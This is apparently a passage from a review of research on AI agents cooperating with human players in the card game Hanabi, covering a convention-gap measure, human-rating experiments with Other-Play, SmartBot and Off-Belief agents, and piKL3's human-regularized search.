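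Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, also tested an agent based on implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker implies without saying it, against a baseline that used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. According to Fukushima and colleagues, the study collected 246 completed surveys. Of the people who played with the implicature agent, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% for the baseline. Hints with an implied purpose apparently seem more human. The result concerns the impression an agent makes, which can come from following a fixed rule, as Full does.

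### Learned models of a partner's beliefs

Other researchers have combined explicit beliefs with learning. Foerster and colleagues did this in BAD, which uses the public belief but works only if everyone knows the policy that the players are following. Another approach gives a reinforcement learning agent a limited number of nested beliefs, such as what it believes about its hand and what it thinks its partner believes. The agent earns an extra reward for sharing private knowledge that its teammates can use.

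*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* addresses play with unfamiliar partners. It trains a belief model on the games of many different policies, so that the model learns to decode conventions in general and can estimate the hidden cards in games by policies it was not trained on. The paper uses this model both for search and to train an agent that responds well to a range of partners, which considerably improved play with unfamiliar agents. This approach is closer than BAD's update to what a person has to do with a stranger, though the model still infers cards and need not represent anyone's intentions.

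A model of a partner can also do harm, because acting on a wrong belief may be worse than having no belief at all. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, work out how accurate such a model has to be. Let $B$ be the benefit of using it, on a scale where 0 is the result of ignoring what teammates are like and 1 is the result of always being right about them. If the model is right with probability $a$, and acting on a wrong belief is worth $\ell$ on the same scale, then

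$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell.$$

When $\ell$ is negative, the model helps only if

$$a > \frac{|\ell|}{1+|\ell|}.$$

If a wrong belief does as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than half the time for its beliefs to help on average. If a wrong belief does three times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 75% of the time. In Hanabi, the amount of harm depends partly on the number of lives left.

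In larger teams, accuracy matters, but so does whether players make the same mistakes, because a player can't cover for a teammate's mistake while making it too. Suppose Alice and Carla each have a 20% chance of misreading Barry, and the team loses a critical card only if both do. The chance of losing the card is 4% if their mistakes are independent and 20% if they always make the same ones.

Beaumaster and Schrater tested a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer which convention a Hanabi partner follows. The model's errors are often the same for every observer. They split their data in 20 ways and checked whether they could use an accuracy threshold to predict when the model would help. In 17 of the 20 splits, at least one use that met the threshold significantly lowered performance.

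Language models had the same problem. GPT-5.4-mini misread teammates 32% of the time, compared with 11% for the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5. But the chance that three copies of the model would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have been 0.15% for the better model. However, 21 of the 73 predictions that Beaumaster and Schrater registered in advance failed. For example, they had expected shared errors to help when the team has only one life, since any misreading can then end the game, but the good and bad effects cancelled out.

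### The convention gap

Scores don't reveal whether players used anything beyond the literal content of hints. In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues proposed a measure to help answer this question. For each card that someone plays, they calculate the literal failure probability. This is the chance that the card won't fit, given only the literal content of past hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

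$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of plays, $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal content.

In an example from the paper, a player knows from hints that one of their cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card could be played only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in their partner's hand and the discard pile. Subtracting these and the cards in the stacks leaves the following copies.

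| Possible card | Copies left | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight copies would not fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position misplayed only 20% of the time, the gap for these plays would be +42.5 percentage points.

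This simple count works because hints have revealed nothing about the other cards in the hand. In general, the calculation has to cover whole hands. If $W(x)$ is the number of ways to deal hand $x$ from the unseen cards, and the player plays card $k$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{x:\; x_k \text{ does not fit}} W(x)}{\sum_{x} W(x)},$$

where both sums include only hands that agree with the literal content of every hint.

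Fukushima and colleagues proved that, over many games, the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

- **Fair shuffle.** Every order of the deck is equally likely.
- **No implied meaning.** The partner's choices convey nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content.
- **No outside information.** The player acts only on the moves so far and the cards they can see.

Under these conditions, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same moves with any deck that fits the record. The moves therefore don't favour any of those decks over the others, and the literal failure probability is correct. A partner who names the colour of a randomly chosen card in the player's hand meets the second condition, but one who prefers to point out playable cards does not. As a check, the researchers simulated two million plays that met all three conditions and found a gap of −0.01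 points.

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. The size of the gap does not measure how much more they conveyed. A player who acts only on certainties has a gap of zero, however much their partner implies.

### People, programs and mixed pairs

The researchers calculated the gap for human pairs on hanab.live, people in Eger and colleagues' public data (now 2,040 games by 228 people), and simulated games between seven rule-based agents.

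| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents' result is less informative than it looks, because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. Their gap on uncertain plays was −3.5 points, mostly because of the reckless agent Flawed. Two other agents, Piers and van den Bergh's, also took risks, and their gaps on uncertain plays were close to zero. Human pairs had a gap of +45.2 points on such plays.

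Human pairs failed on 5.3% of their plays. If they had played the card with the lowest literal failure probability on each of the same turns, 15.6% would have failed. If they had played the most recently hinted card, 26.7% would have failed. They must have been using other information, and the timing of hints helped to predict which card they chose.

Most of the gap came from cards that exactly one hint had pointed to, which made up 65% of the human pairs' plays. Another 5% were cards that no hint had touched, as in a finesse. Going by the hints' literal content, 68.5% of these should have failed, but only 22.3% did. When people with AI partners played untouched cards, 84.3% failed, compared with a predicted 72.2%. None of the three AI partners gives hints meant to get an untouched card played. Two of them try to point out playable cards directly, and the third, Outer, often does, so a card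 they haven't hinted at is probably less likely to be playable than the hints' literal content suggests.

The results also depended on which AI partner people had.

| AI partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three agents, and Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, on average, than the other agents' hints did. But when people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and only about 8% of the time if it came from Full or Intentional. This supports Eger and colleagues' reason for using the maxim of relation. Hints that give more information are not necessarily more useful to people than hints with an obvious purpose.

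Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays in this data set, while the median participant played two games. Giving every participant equal weight lowers the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points. All 22 participants who played at least three games with each of the partners Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. The difference between Full and Intentional is less reliable and disappears when every participant has equal weight.

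The comparison between human pairs and people with AI partners is weaker, because the games come from different websites with different players. Many people on hanab.live have learned a published convention system, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual pairs. The site's records also can't rule out that players exchanged information in the chat or through how long they took to move.

### The gap across Off-Belief levels

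Off-Belief Learning offers a cleaner comparison because it produces agents at successive levels, and agents at each level infer more from each other's moves than those at the level below. Fukushima and colleagues took one trained agent from each level and ran 1,000 games in which it played with a copy of itself.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
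| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The level-1 agent mostly plays cards that look safe from the literal content of hints. Higher-level agents play cards that look much riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1. From level 2 on, the failure rate hardly changes while the gap keeps growing, so a larger gap does not mean better play. The same is true in games with people. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays and misplayed 15% of the time, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never misplayed. Under strict scoring, people's average score was highest with Intentional (12.1) and lowest with Outer (2.9).

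Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving a gap near zero. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was only +0.1 points. The gap was −19.5 on cards that no hint had touched, but gains on hinted cards, which were more common, offset it.

### Inference or habit

A positive gap does not require reasoning about intentions. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a program that simply plays the hinted card, with a partner that points out playable cards. The gap reached +15.5 points, almost as high as for people with AI partners. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a player who works out what a partner means from one who has learned a useful habit.

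People seem to have played with Outer partly out of habit. They kept taking the same risks even though Outer's hints were a much poorer guide, and they misplayed about as often as if they had always played the card that looked safest. Eger and colleagues found that scores with Outer fell as people played more games. They suggest that people had learned to expect purposeful hints from playing with the other agents, and that this expectation misled them when they played with Outer. But the agent changed at random from game to game, so even someone who thought carefully about their partner's intentions would have needed a few turns to notice the change.

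Fukushima and colleagues propose switching players between partners to separate the two explanations. After a switch from Full to Outer, a player who models their partner should start to distrust hints once a few have turned out to have no purpose, while a player who relies on habit should keep misplaying for much longer.

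## Controlled experiments with human teammates

Eger and colleagues assigned each game one of three agents at random. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 122 of the 228 people in the public data from that experiment played with only one agent. Comparisons between agents are more reliable when every participant plays a fixed number of games with each agent. Three later experiments used this design with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and two also asked participants what they thought of their teammates.

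### The first test of Other-Play

Hu and colleagues tested in 2020 whether Other-Play, their method of relabelling colours during training, produced agents that could play with people. They recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, a version of SAD. The researchers told them nothing about either agent and alternated which one came first. Some deals are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent.

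| | Other-Play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. If neither agent were better, a result at least this favourable to Other-Play would occur about 0.4% of the time.

These averages use partial scoring. Strict scoring counts unfinished games as zero. With Other-Play, 11 of the 20 teams finished their games, so the strict average could be at most 13.75, even if all 11 had scored 25. With the self-play agent, only three teams finished, so it could be at most 3.75.

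The self-play agent was a strong baseline. It averaged 20.99 points when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed, while Other-Play agents averaged about 22 with each other. The gap was about one point in this cross-play but more than six points with people, so cross-play scores were a poor guide to how badly the self-play agent would do.

Hu and colleagues had also played with a closely related Other-Play agent themselves. It tended to use colour hints to protect a card or prepare for a later rank hint. They thought experienced players would not normally do this but would find it easy to understand.

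### Other-Play and SmartBot

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an Other-Play agent with the rule-based SmartBot. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more because, unlike SmartBot, it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners.

The 29 participants learned the rules, played a practice game, and then played three games in a row with each agent. They did not know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. After every game, they rated 12 statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end they compared the two agents directly. Sessions took place by video call and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the person with the highest score received another $50.

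The researchers found no significant difference in score between the agents (p = 0.709). But in the final survey, people significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions:

- which agent they preferred to play with
- which they trusted more
- which they understood better
- which understood them better
- which was the better player
- which was more reliable
- which had the better understanding of the game.

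Participants were split on the eighth question, about which agent caused more mental workload. Some people reported little effort with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it, so little effort did not necessarily mean that it was easy to play with.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, says in an article about the experiment that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent, SmartBot. The paper supports only the weaker claim that their answers favoured SmartBot on average.

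Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more points with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Each total covers three games, so participant 20 averaged more than 23 points with Other-Play and fewer than 12 with SmartBot. The $50 prize gave people a reason to care about points, but points evidently did not determine which teammate they liked.

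Participants' comments suggest why some disliked playing with Other-Play. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another said the agent's bad play had given them a headache. A third thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that Other-Play seemed to know the rules but didn't play like part of a team.

### Experience made the dislike stronger

Siu and colleagues asked participants to rate their experience with Hanabi from 1 to 7, and compared the 19 who chose 6 or 7 with the 10 who chose a lower number. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. Their ratings were 0.75 standard deviations lower for whether the team was playing well, and more than one standard deviation lower for good teamwork, comfort, whether they understood the agent's intentions and whether they felt it understood theirs.

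These tests treat the three games each person played with an agent as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Someone who disliked Other-Play after one game probably still disliked it after the next. Differences of more than one standard deviation would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but their exact size is uncertain because the less experienced group had only ten people.

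Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. This fits with how experienced players use conventions. Someone who has learned that a hint on a new card means "play this" expects a good partner to act accordingly and will notice whenever the agent doesn't, while a beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

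The researchers also report that experience correlated significantly with the score in games with SmartBot (r = 0.25) but not with Other-Play (r = 0.19). They take this as further evidence that experts could not use their knowledge when playing with Other-Play. But the correlations differ by only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance with 87 games for each agent.

### How large a difference the experiment could miss

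In places, the 2021 paper wrongly treats the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.709) as showing that people scored equally well with both agents. A difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if the agents were equally good, but it might also be common if one were somewhat better.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much better. For ten of the 29 participants, the total with one agent was at least 17 points higher than the total with the other, or nearly six points per game. If the differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 6 points per game. The standard error of the average difference is then

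$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{29}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the estimate. If people really scored two points more per game with one of the agents, an experiment of this size would miss it more than half the time.

To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of one point and the same spread of scores, this would take at least 140 people.

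The experiment still rules out a very large difference. In simulated games that Siu and colleagues later ran with other kinds of agent, Other-Play averaged six points more than SmartBot. If people had played like those agents, even this small experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference that large.

Luck with the cards caused some of the spread. Siu and colleagues deliberately did not control the decks, because they thought the 2020 test, which used only two, had covered too little of the game. Hu and colleagues, however, report a separate comparison for each of 20 decks. Giving two people the same deck, as they did, removes some of the luck without limiting the test to a few decks.

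### Ratings of eight agents

The 2021 experiment could not show why people preferred SmartBot because it compared only two agents, which differed in their conventions, their mistakes and how they discarded, as well as in whether they were learned or hand-written. In 2025, Siu and colleagues published a much larger experiment with 241 people and eight agents, including one that moved at random. They first measured properties of the agents that could be calculated without human players, such as their scores with other agents and the variety of their moves, and then checked which properties correlated with better ratings from people.

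Human teammates rated agents trained with Off-Belief Learning among the best, which is strong evidence that people don't dislike agents simply for being learned. These agents' conventions start from the literal content of hints, so a person who knows no special conventions can probably understand much of what they do. Other-Play, by contrast, still allows codes that a person could not guess.

The team's score was a poor guide to people's opinions. With the random agent excluded, the correlation between the score and people's rating of the teamwork was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The agents' scores with other kinds of agent were no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.05 that was not statistically significant. In 2021, too, people preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, although Other-Play scores much higher with other kinds of agent.

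Whether the random agent is included matters, because a single extreme case can create a correlation. Suppose seven agents average 12 points and a rating of 4, with standard deviations of 2 points and 0.5, and their scores and ratings are uncorrelated. Adding a random agent that scores 1 point and gets a rating of 2 raises the correlation from zero to 0.73. This would show only that people dislike a partner who plays at random, whereas developers need to know which of several competent agents people will prefer.

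People may care about the score even though its correlation with their ratings was only 0.20. If most teams had similar scores, differences in score could explain little of the variation in ratings. People may also care about how many points the team could have scored, and blame the agent for a loss they saw coming.

### Dominated moves

People gave worse ratings to agents that made dominated moves, and these moves predicted people's opinions better than the score did. In game theory, a move is dominated if some other move is at least as good in every situation the player could be in, and better in at least one. In Hanabi, the clearest examples are playing a card that the player knows won't fit and discarding a card that the player knows is playable.

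Suppose the red stack is at 1 and hints have told the agent that it holds the red 2. If it plays the card, the team scores a point. If it discards the card, the team gets back a hint token but now needs the other red 2. Someone has to draw that card if nobody has it yet, and the team will probably use the token it just gained to point it out. If the other red 2 is already in the discard pile, the team can no longer score the four remaining red points.

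Discarding the card is no better when the partner already knows that they hold the other red 2, because the agent could play its own copy and let the partner discard theirs for the same point and the same token. The discard makes sense only as an agreed signal to the partner, and otherwise wastes a card. The H-Group has such a convention, in which a player discards a playable card to tell a teammate to play an unhinted copy.

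Discarding a card that the agent knows is playable probably loses so much goodwill for several reasons. The person can see the agent's cards, so they know at once what the team has lost. They have usually used one or two hint tokens to identify the card, and the discard wastes those hints. They also can't blame bad luck or an unclear hint, as they could if the agent misplayed a card it knew only to be red. The agent seems not to have listened, which is what the participant in the 2021 experiment complained about.

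A self-play agent can make moves like this and still score well with a copy of itself. The copy may read the discard as a signal, or the mistake may come up too rarely in training to matter. A human partner doesn't know the signal, and may much more often give hints that lead to the mistake.

### What eight agents can and cannot show

With 241 participants, the average rating of each agent was fairly precise, but there were only seven agents besides the random one. Each agent has a single score for play with other agents, so a correlation between these scores and the average ratings rests on seven data points and has to be above 0.75 or below −0.75 to be statistically significant. Even with the random agent included, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the real relationship could be anywhere from slightly negative to very strong.

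The eight agents were not independent examples either. Off-Belief agents share a training method, so they probably share many habits. If people like them, the reason could be that they make few dominated moves, that they give literal hints, or something else they have in common. The researchers also tried many measures on the same few agents, which makes it more likely that one measure matched the ratings by chance.

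The small correlation with cross-play scores is therefore weak evidence that such scores are useless in general. It does show that they did not predict preferences among these agents, several of which researchers had designed to do well in cross-play. The result for dominated moves is more convincing than its statistics alone, because it agrees with what people said in 2021 and with how the game works.

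An experiment could directly test whether dominated moves lower people's ratings of an agent. In 2021, Siu and colleagues suggested adding a filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. Researchers could give half the participants an Other-Play agent with this filter and the other half the same agent without it, using the same decks. If the first group rated its agent higher, the dominated moves would have to be the reason, since nothing else about the agent would differ.

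In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory article, Ross Allen, one of the researchers, proposed a different remedy, predicting that people would trust the same agent more if it could explain a strange move after the game. Explanations might help when a move has a good reason that people cannot see, but there is usually no good reason for a dominated move. Another approach is to train agents on human play. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) held a contest between four agents with a human partner, and an agent trained this way had the highest average score.

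### Comparing agents with a human partner

None of these experiments shows how people would have rated another person in the agent's place. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) included human partners in an experiment with 94 students. They mainly wanted to check two questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team.

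Each student played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. Students played with the agents in one session and with a person in another, and the researchers varied the order. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| What people rated | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
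| How cooperative the partner was | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Their own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On the first measure, Rainbow was 1.22 standard deviations below Piers, while Piers was only 0.23 below the human partners. Attig and colleagues had predicted this order because Piers follows rules that resemble human play, and earlier research had shown that agents trained with one partner usually play badly with others. Rainbow's low ratings are therefore not evidence about learned agents in general, and an Off-Belief agent might have done much better.

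Students did not know during the games whether they were playing with a person, but the researchers told them before they filled in the questionnaires. Some may have rated a partner lower after learning that it was a program, which could explain part or all of the small gap between Piers and the human partners. This effect is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two agents, since students knew that both were programs when they rated them.

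Piers does not consider why its partner gave a hint, yet students rated it almost as cooperative as another person. So an agent doesn't need theory of mind to seem like a good teammate, at least over two games with students. Seeming competent may be enough, since in all three conditions the cooperation rating correlated more strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.67 to 0.84) than with how warm it seemed (0.43 to 0.59).

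One item on the original questionnaire came closer to measuring theory of mind. It asked whether the partner could realise that the two players had different approaches to the goal. People were less confident about answering it than any other item, and with Piers and human partners their answers were only weakly related to their other ratings. Attig and colleagues removed the item, which was reasonable, but these results also suggest that people find it hard to tell from a couple of games whether a partner has understood how they think.

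People's ratings of their own contribution hardly changed from one partner to another. With Rainbow, people who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have a flattering view of themselves, or the game may leave them little choice but to contribute, since nobody can play Hanabi without cooperating. When a game went badly, people seem to have blamed the agent. Two players who misread each other are both responsible, but each sees only the other's mistakes clearly, because they can see the other's cards and not their own.

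People's impressions of an agent can also depend on features unrelated to the quality of its moves. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation* examined how long an agent appears to think and whether it is as willing to take risks as its human partner, as well as how well it works out its own cards. Researchers comparing agents should therefore make sure they all take about the same time to move.

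### Who took part and how long they played

The samples differ in ways that could affect the results. The club members in the 2020 experiment knew the game but weren't experts, while most people in the 2021 experiment considered themselves experienced. Since experienced players disliked Other-Play the most, a 2021 sample with more beginners would probably have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot. Attig and colleagues recruited students by email and in lectures. The students' average age was 23, and about four-fifths were women.

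People also had different reasons to take part. The students received course credit regardless of how well they played. In the 2021 experiment, the $10 gift card came to between $4 and $7 an hour, so most participants probably joined out of interest in the game. Only the prize depended on points, and with 29 people competing for it, a player who had a bad first game had little reason to keep trying.

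All these experiments were short. In the 2021 experiment, people scored significantly higher in their second set of three games than in their first (p = 0.009), whichever agent they played with first. The researchers think people were adapting. They had balanced the order of the agents, so this did not favour either one, but it shows that scores were still changing when the experiment ended. The 2020 scores come from a single game with each agent, so they are closer to a measure of how well people play with an unfamiliar agent.

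Human teams normally have much longer to get used to each other. Siu and colleagues point out that people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, but they could do neither with these agents. Someone who played 50 games with Other-Play might learn to read its hints and come to value the points it scores, but might also get more and more annoyed by the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by having people play with one agent for several weeks, rating it as they go, then asking them to choose a partner for the last few games.

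## Agents built from records of human games

The simplest way to train an agent on records of human games is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict, and so imitate, the recorded moves. A neural network receives everything one player saw up to a certain turn and gives each legal move a probability. Training raises the probability of the move the player made. During play, the clone makes the move with the highest probability.

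Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a clone on about 235,000 unfiltered two-player games from Board Game Arena, which averaged 15.88 points. In games held back for testing, the clone's first choice matched the person's move 64% of the time. Playing with a copy of itself, it averaged 19.72 points, almost four more than the people it imitated. Different players make different mistakes, so a clone that always chooses the most likely move avoids many of them.

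### How small errors lose games

Cloning alone is fragile because an agent's own errors lead it to positions that people rarely reach. Suppose two clones play together, and each turn has a 2% chance of producing a move that no person would make. A two-player game on hanab.live lasts about 66 turns, so the chance of finishing one without such a move is $0.98^{66}$, or 26%. After the first odd move, the partner has few recorded examples to draw on, so its reply is more likely to be odd too.

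Dizdarević and colleagues saw this pattern in clones trained on about 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live. The two best clones averaged roughly 19.6 and 19.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, and lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games. In the games they finished, they averaged about 22 and 23 points, calculated by dividing each overall average by the share of games finished. This is close to the human average of 23.09. With three players, where there were fewer than half as many games to learn from, they lost 76% and 66% of their games.

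Cloning also has trouble matching strong players who plan ahead. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, training on stronger chess players improves the clones by much less than the difference in strength between the players.

### Training a partner for the clone

A clone can also serve as a training partner. An agent plays a huge number of games with the fixed clone and learns the best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. This would produce the ideal teammate for people if the clone modeled them perfectly, but the agent also learns to exploit any flaws in the clone.

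Suppose the agent plays as Alice and repeats a hint that Barry has already received. People seldom waste a hint token this way, so the clone playing Barry was trained on hardly any examples of how to respond, and it happens to play its newest card. The agent learns to repeat old hints whenever Barry's newest card is playable. This earns points with the clone but would confuse a human partner.

The best response that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.19 points with their clone, while the clone averaged only 19.72 with a copy of itself. This gap made them suspect that the best response was exploiting the clone. The scores alone don't prove this, since a strong player can also raise a weak partner's score without exploiting it. Dizdarević and colleagues have more direct evidence that such agents play less like humans. They trained a best response to a clone of a small set of human games.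 The clone predicted 46% of human moves in a test set, and the best response predicted only 25%.

### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues designed piKL3 to stay close to human play while fixing these weaknesses. The name combines π, the usual symbol for a policy, with KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The process starts with a better model of human players. For each move $a$, the program takes the clone's estimate $\pi_h(a)$ of how likely a person is to make it. It then simulates the rest of the game to estimate the final score $Q(a)$. The two combine as

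$$P(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

These probabilities give the highest possible value of

$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{\pi_h(a)},$$

which is the expected score minus a penalty for departing from human play. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose Alice has three possible moves:

| Alice's move | Human probability | Expected score | Probability at λ = 10 | Probability at λ = 1 |
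|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard her oldest card | 60% | 21 | 57% | 31% |
| Tell Barry about a playable card | 35% | 22 | 37% | 50% |
| Repeat an old hint | 5% | 23 | 6% | 19% |

At $\lambda = 10$ the program plays almost exactly as people do. At $\lambda = 1$ it gives the hint, which is better than the discard and still a normal human move. It would choose the strange third move only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.5. In general, if the program always picks the move with the highest $P(a)$, it will choose a move that people make a tenth as often as another only if the less common move's expected score is at least $\lambda \ln 10$, or about $2.3\lambda$, points higher.

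A moderate amount of search can make a model better at predicting human moves. In chess, it raised accuracy on moves by players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, presumably because those players also look ahead. In Hanabi, the same approach predicted human moves about as well as behavioral cloning or better, and it scored much higher in the game.

Hu and colleagues used this search to generate 250,000 new games, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. In each game, each player drew a value of $\lambda$ near 1, 2, 5 or 10, so the games covered a range of skill. A network trained on these games was then paired with a copy of itself. It averaged 21.81 points when set to play like the $\lambda = 10$ players and 22.66 when set to play like the $\lambda = 1$ players. Both players searched independently in the generated games. Independent search had badly lowered SPARTA's scores when SmartBot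 was the blueprint, but it did less harm here because both players stayed close to the same model of human play.

Next, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to this improved model. When the agent chooses a move, it adds a penalty for unhuman moves to the estimated value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_h(a)\,\big].$$

This is the same rule as before, but with $\lambda$ at only 0.1. If half of all players would make one move and only one in a thousand would make another, the rare move's expected score must be at least 0.62 points higher for the agent to choose it. That is enough to discourage tricks that work slightly better with the model but would confuse a person. The finished agent averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 points with the models of different skill levels.

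Finally, the agent searches again during play, because people will still do things that neither the model nor the agent encountered in training. Simulating a few turns is often enough to reveal a disastrous move. This search stays close to the trained best response instead of the original clone, with $\lambda$ set to 2. If one move has a tenth of another's probability under the best response, it must therefore look 4.6 points better to make up the difference, so the search mostly corrects serious mistakes.

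### piKL3 with players of mixed skill

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through Reddit, Facebook, Board Game Arena's forum and other channels. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Chat was disabled, all the players had random usernames, and the agents paused longer before difficult moves so that their timing would not reveal that they were AI.

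The table shows the average scores under strict scoring. Participants rated their own skill.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

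Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. But piKL3's lead over the experts was 2.6 points, and the standard errors of the two averages were 1.3 and 1.5. Unless people's scores with piKL3 and with the experts were strongly correlated, a lead this size could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on how many of the participants were experts. Non-experts scored about 4.8 points more with piKL3 than with a human expert, while experts scored 3.9 points less. If more than about 56% of the participants had been experts, the average score would have been higher with a human expert as the partner.

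The human experts did badly with beginners mainly because their teams often lost all their lives. Judging from the beginners' average and its standard error, this happened in nine or ten of those 17 games, and the rest averaged around 20 points. An expert who expects a partner to know advanced conventions can easily cause misplays. Most of these experts also had little practice with strangers, since advanced players usually play with people they know. Expert participants, who shared conventions with the experts they were paired with, averaged 23.14.

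### piKL3 with experts

Hu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two agents in the first experiment, so they ran another in which expert players alternated between the agents for up to 20 games. The players knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.21 | 22.5% |
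| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 | 31.9% |

The reported p-values are 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games. They match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests on the same figures would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The games were also not independent, because each expert played many of them. This experiment does not establish that piKL3 is the better partner for experts, though it may well be. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so it is also unclear which of them would account for any advantage.

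Both agents did well by the standards of earlier experiments with people, but they needed far more human data than would be available for most cooperative tasks. Hu and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

### A model of a single player

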